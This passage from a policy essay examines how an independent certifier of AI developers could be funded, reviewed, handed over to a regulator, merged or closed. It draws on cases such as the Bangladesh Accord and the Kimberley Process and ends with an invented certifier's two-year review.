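The certifier needs its money before it publishes anything unpopular. Suppose Larkfield, the hypothetical developer, pays its levy every January, and the certifier refuses it a certificate in November. Larkfield could retaliate within weeks by withholding its next payment. If it had paid for two years in advance, it would have to wait longer, but the certifier would face the same pressure as the second year ended. A rolling commitment would be better, with each year's payment covering the year after next.

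The European Commission that controlled navigation on the lower Danube from 1856 is an older example of a body with independent income. It collected dues from ships, kept its own treasury and could borrow on private markets. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni thinks its authority and expertise helped it survive the First World War, although the victors replaced several of its members. It closed in 1939.

Staff matter as well. Gray found that organisations were more likely to be alive if their secretariats could act independently and were in cities where people wanted to work. The study used the US State Department's hardship pay for each city to estimate how well the city could attract good staff, so its evidence on staff quality is indirect. More directly, a review of the Caribbean Community, whose secretariat is in Guyana, found that young professionals tended to stay just long enough to improve their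 CVs. An AI certifier would face a similar problem if developers hired away the auditors it had trained.

Even good staff may be too slow. Rosenbacke and colleagues use the term "review debt" for the backlog that builds up when a company trains or releases a new generation of AI before anyone has properly assessed the problems found in the last one. A certifier can measure its own review debt. If Larkfield replaces its main model every four months and the certifier takes six months to report, every finding about how well the monitor works will be about a model that has already been replaced. The certifier could then narrow its audits, hire more people or stop making that kind of finding.

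The certification body should revise its criteria at least once a year, and after any serious incident that a certified procedure failed to prevent. It should explain which incident or finding prompted each revision, so that outsiders can see whether the criteria are keeping up with new incidents and findings.

Finally, the certifier has to know whether anyone uses its judgements. Website visits and logos on developers' sales pages are weak evidence. A hospital rejecting a bid, or an insurer changing a premium, because of an exception on a certificate is much better evidence.

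The certifier should also keep a record of the times it considered suspending a certificate and decided not to. Rosenbacke and colleagues want supervisors to record their decisions not to act and have someone review those decisions. They give the example of the Swiss financial regulator, which had been concerned about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest powers before the bank collapsed in 2023. Without such a record, an outsider could not tell whether a certifier had found no serious problems or had avoided confrontation.

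### Testing a proposed sunset clause

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose funding and closure terms for their small body, which would judge organisations' public answers about who can stop an AI system. Participating laboratories and asset owners, such as pension funds, would pay a levy into a pooled account run at arm's length. No contributor could provide more than 20% of the money, and the body would need two years of funding before it published its first judgement. If no laboratory or fund had participated after two years, the body would dissolve and announce that it had done so.

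The two-year commitment is the best part, because it protects the first judgements from retaliation. The 20% cap is also sensible, but it means the body needs at least five contributors. If it had exactly five, any one of them could put the body in breach of its own rules by leaving, because the other four would have to provide 25% each on average. Ten equal contributors would be much safer, since five could leave before the cap became a problem.

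The sunset clause would mostly close a body that had never got going, and would not close one that worked badly. The levy comes from participants, so if nobody participates, there is no levy and probably no first judgement. If five contributors do pay for two years, and paying counts as participation, the body has already met the condition for staying open. The clause is still worth having, because an idle body with a website might reassure people.

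A participation test could also encourage leniency, though how much depends on the threshold. Under the proposed terms, one participant is enough. A body with eight participants could survive offending any one of them, but a body with only one would have to keep that developer satisfied to survive. A higher threshold would make this worse, because if the body needed six developers and had exactly six, any of them could threaten to close it by withdrawing.

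Developers could close the body by not taking part, and they wouldn't need to agree on a boycott, because each could wait to see what the others did. A single pension fund could keep it open by taking part, which is a good reason to admit investors. But the body would then survive even if no developer answered its questions.

A certifier could avoid most of these problems by basing any decision to close on how good its work is and how much people use it. If every developer refused an audit but buyers regularly consulted its list of refusals, the certifier would still be useful.

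### Handing over to a regulator: the Bangladesh Accord

A factory safety scheme in Bangladesh shows how hard it can be to end a temporary scheme well. In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Dhaka collapsed, killing more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. International clothing brands and trade unions then signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety, which was to run for five years. Independent engineers inspected the factories, and the brands had to stop buying from any that refused to make repairs. The Accord was a contract that unions could enforce against brands in court, so it had more power than a non-binding certifier would.

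As the end date approached, the national regulator was not ready. *Accord on garment factory safety to continue* (2017) reports that the Accord would stay until the regulator had shown it could inspect factories, get hazards fixed, enforce the law, publish its progress and resolve workers' complaints fairly. A committee of brands, unions, factory owners, the government and the International Labour Organization would check progress twice a year. Once the committee was satisfied, a six-month handover would begin.

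Those were good conditions, but the government did not wait for them to be met. It ordered the Accord to close by 30 November 2018, claiming that its own regulator was fully able to do the job, according to Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Bangladesh Accord to continue operations for 281 working days*. The Accord disagreed, and the two sides went to court. A settlement in May 2019 gave the Accord 281 more working days, after which a new organisation, the RMG Sustainability Council, would take over its staff and infrastructure.

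When the council took over from the Accord in June 2020, factory owners got seats and the unions' share of the votes fell from half to a third. CCC, WRC and MSN's *Backsliding Toward Disaster?* (2025), a memo by three labour rights groups, argues that this change weakened enforcement. The council cut off 24 factories in 2021, 17 in 2022, 12 in 2023 and five in the first ten months of 2024.

The labour groups helped to campaign for the original Accord, and the fall could partly reflect safer factories. Their other evidence is stronger. The council had given factories that seemed cooperative an extra grace period, and the minutes of a 2023 board meeting record that it had become "much easier" for factories to escape escalating penalties. Of the 57 factories the council had cut off by October 2024, at least 44 were still exporting more than 60 days later. The memo attributes these failures to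 the board rather than to the senior staff, whom it describes as competent, so inheriting good inspectors does not seem to have preserved their independence.

The brands' legal obligations continued separately. Eastern Eye's *Retailers unions extend worker safety accord in Bangladesh* reports that the council had not taken over the power to bring retailers to court. Eastern Eye's *Retailers unions agree to extend Bangladesh workers safety accord by 3 months* describes how unions threatened in 2021 to leave the council unless retailers renewed the part of the agreement containing that power, which the retailers did. The current version of the agreement, the International Accord, had 300 brands in September 2026 and also covers Pakistan. Its Bangladesh agreement expires on 31 December 2026. Textalks' *International Accord reaches 300 brands as Pakistan safety programme expands* puts average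 progress on repairs in Bangladesh at 81% and reports that the parties are preparing to negotiate a renewal.

A certifier of AI developers should agree early on with a future regulator what conditions the regulator must meet before taking over. Neither should decide alone whether those conditions have been met, because the certifier's staff may want to keep their jobs and the regulator may want control. The certifier should also refuse to transfer its name to any successor in which developers would hold more votes than they held in the certifier. It could still lose a dispute with its host government, so it should register in a country that has no frontier developer to protect.

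Some handovers work. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that New York's banks once supervised one another through a clearing house, which examined members when rumours spread and could expel them. Laws later took over this supervision.

### Merging with a larger organisation

A technical certifier may well end by merging with another body, and this can be a good outcome. The Global Partnership on AI began in 2020 with 14 countries and the European Union as founding members. It ran expert projects on putting principles for responsible AI into practice. The OECD hosted its secretariat and also had its own AI programme. In July 2024 the OECD and the Global Partnership combined their AI work in a single partnership of 44 members under the Global Partnership's name.

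This reduced duplication and gave the work a more permanent home. A certifier running short of money might make a similar arrangement with the OECD. But the OECD's Hiroshima framework lists companies without checking their reports, so if the merged body used one logo for both listed and certified companies, the certificate would lose most of its value. The merger agreement should therefore keep the two lists separate and preserve the certifier's record of refusals and withdrawals, which developers might prefer to see deleted.

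### When a critic leaves

A certifier can lose credibility while its budget and membership hardly change. The Global Network Initiative brings technology companies together with human rights groups, investors and academics. Member companies promise to protect users' privacy and freedom of expression, and outside assessors check how they do it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, resigned in October 2013, after Edward Snowden's disclosures about US surveillance. The foundation felt it could no longer sign joint statements that relied on what companies told it about their security and internal processes, because the US government could stop the companies from telling the whole truth.

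A few months later, the initiative's board found Google, Microsoft and Yahoo compliant with its principles. The assessors may have done their job properly, but secrecy laws had prevented them from examining much of how the companies responded to national security requests, which was what worried the public most.

Global Witness, a campaign group, helped expose how diamonds paid for wars in Africa. Under the Kimberley Process, which began in 2003, governments certify that rough diamonds are "conflict-free". Global Witness left the scheme in December 2011, soon after members agreed to let Zimbabwe export diamonds from the Marange fields, where soldiers had killed miners. The scheme defines conflict diamonds as those that finance rebel groups, so violence by a government's own forces did not count. A certificate could therefore be accurate under that definition and still mislead a buyer.

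Both schemes outlived these departures. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, a study of organisations made up of states, finds that an organisation is more likely to die when a larger share of its members leaves. It also links the exit of a dominant regional power to the organisation's survival, and many such powers return, often after reforms. One departing critic is a very small share of the membership, so the organisation may be under little pressure to change, even if the critic was the main reason outsiders trusted it.

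A certifier should review itself when an independent board member or civil society group resigns. It could publish the full resignation letter beside its list of certificates and ask an outsider to report on the complaint within 60 days. If the complaint concerned access, as the Electronic Frontier Foundation's did, the certifier should either state on each affected certificate what access was missing or withdraw the certificate.

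### How to close

Institutions should weaken gradually under stress rather than fail all at once, which Rost (2026) calls institutional resilience in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*. A certifier that is running out of money should first stop accepting new applicants, then stop renewing certificates. It should keep checking the certificates still in force, and suspending them when necessary, for as long as it can. This requires a reserve that it can spend only on winding down.

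The certifier should publish a notice on the day it decides to close, giving the reason, the name of any successor, and a list of every certificate still in force with the date it ends. If it is closing because its audits were unreliable, it should say so plainly in the notice, since customers may need to reconsider decisions they have already made.

Certificates can stay live only while somebody checks the conditions they depend on. A certifier that is closing could use a financial reserve to keep a small team doing this for up to six months. If it has no reserve, all certificates should end on the day it gives notice of closure. A successor should review each developer's file and issue its own certificate, because its criteria may differ. International rules for accredited certifiers of management systems similarly give clients up to six months to move if their certifier closes.

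Unresolved findings must not be lost when the certifier closes. Suppose the auditors have found that some of Larkfield's agents send no logs, and Larkfield has appealed. The appeal panel could have 60 days to decide. If it can't decide in that time, the certifier should publish the finding as "unresolved", with Larkfield's reply beside it. If a finding suggests immediate danger, the certifier should also tell the relevant government, under a contract clause that permits this.

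The confidential files need more care. The certifier should return or destroy Larkfield's technical documents but keep enough of its own working papers to allow an investigation if a certificate later proves false. An independent custodian, such as a law firm that does no work for developers, could hold these papers for seven years and open them only under conditions written in the contract. Notes of private interviews with employees should never go to the employer, and should go to a successor only with the employee's consent. The contracts should prevent a liquidator from selling any of the files, and a successor controlled by developers should not receive their competitors' records.

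### An invented certifier and its two-year review

Suppose six developers and five outside funders, a mix of governments and foundations, set up a certifier called the Process Office. Each of the 11 pays $1 million a year, so they have paid $22 million by the time the Office issues its first certificate two years later. Each also pays $200,000 once into a closing reserve of $2.2 million.

The developers' $6 million a year pays for six audits. The outside funders' $5 million covers the rest: $3 million for 12 permanent staff, $1.2 million for repeating a fifth of the checks, and $800,000 for revising criteria and hearing appeals.

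If Larkfield left after the first two years, the Office would lose $1 million a year in income but save $1.2 million, because it would no longer have to audit Larkfield or repeat any of those checks. It could therefore afford to refuse Larkfield a certificate. Even if all six developers left, each of the five outside funders would provide exactly 20% of the income, so the Office would still meet the proposed cap. It could spend the funders' money on publishing refusals and reviewing developers' public documents.

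After two years, three reviewers decide whether the Office should continue. None of them has worked for the Office or for a developer in the past two years. They apply tests that the Office published before it opened. The results might look like this.

| Test | Needed for renewal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat checks that agree with the first auditors | 95% | 97% |
| Gaps found in a set of fake company records | 32 of 40 | 29 of 40 |
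| Reports published before the developer replaced its main model | 80% | 9 of 11 (82%) |
| Documented decisions by buyers, insurers or governments that used a finding | 15 | 21 |

The fake records test whether auditors notice gaps that nobody has pointed out. A team that normally finds 90% of gaps would score below the pass mark of 32 less than 2% of the time, assuming that finding one gap doesn't change the chance of finding another. A team that normally finds 70% would still pass about one time in nine, so the reviewers should repeat the test with new records each year.

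Neither the number of participating developers nor the number of certificates refused is a test of whether the body is working. A quota for refusals would only give auditors a reason to be harsh.

If the Office passes every test, it continues for three years. If it fails one, it gets one more year and a published plan for fixing the problem, and it can't accept new applicants during that year. It closes if it fails two or more tests in one review, or the same test twice in a row. It also closes if a regulator has met the agreed conditions for taking over.

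In this case the Office failed one test, so it gets another year. It retrains its auditors and hires two specialists, but the following year its team finds only 30 of the 40 gaps. The five developers that still hold certificates ask the reviewers to keep the Office open. Its rules require it to close, although a rule based on participation would have let it continue. It starts the six-month procedure with its reserve untouched.
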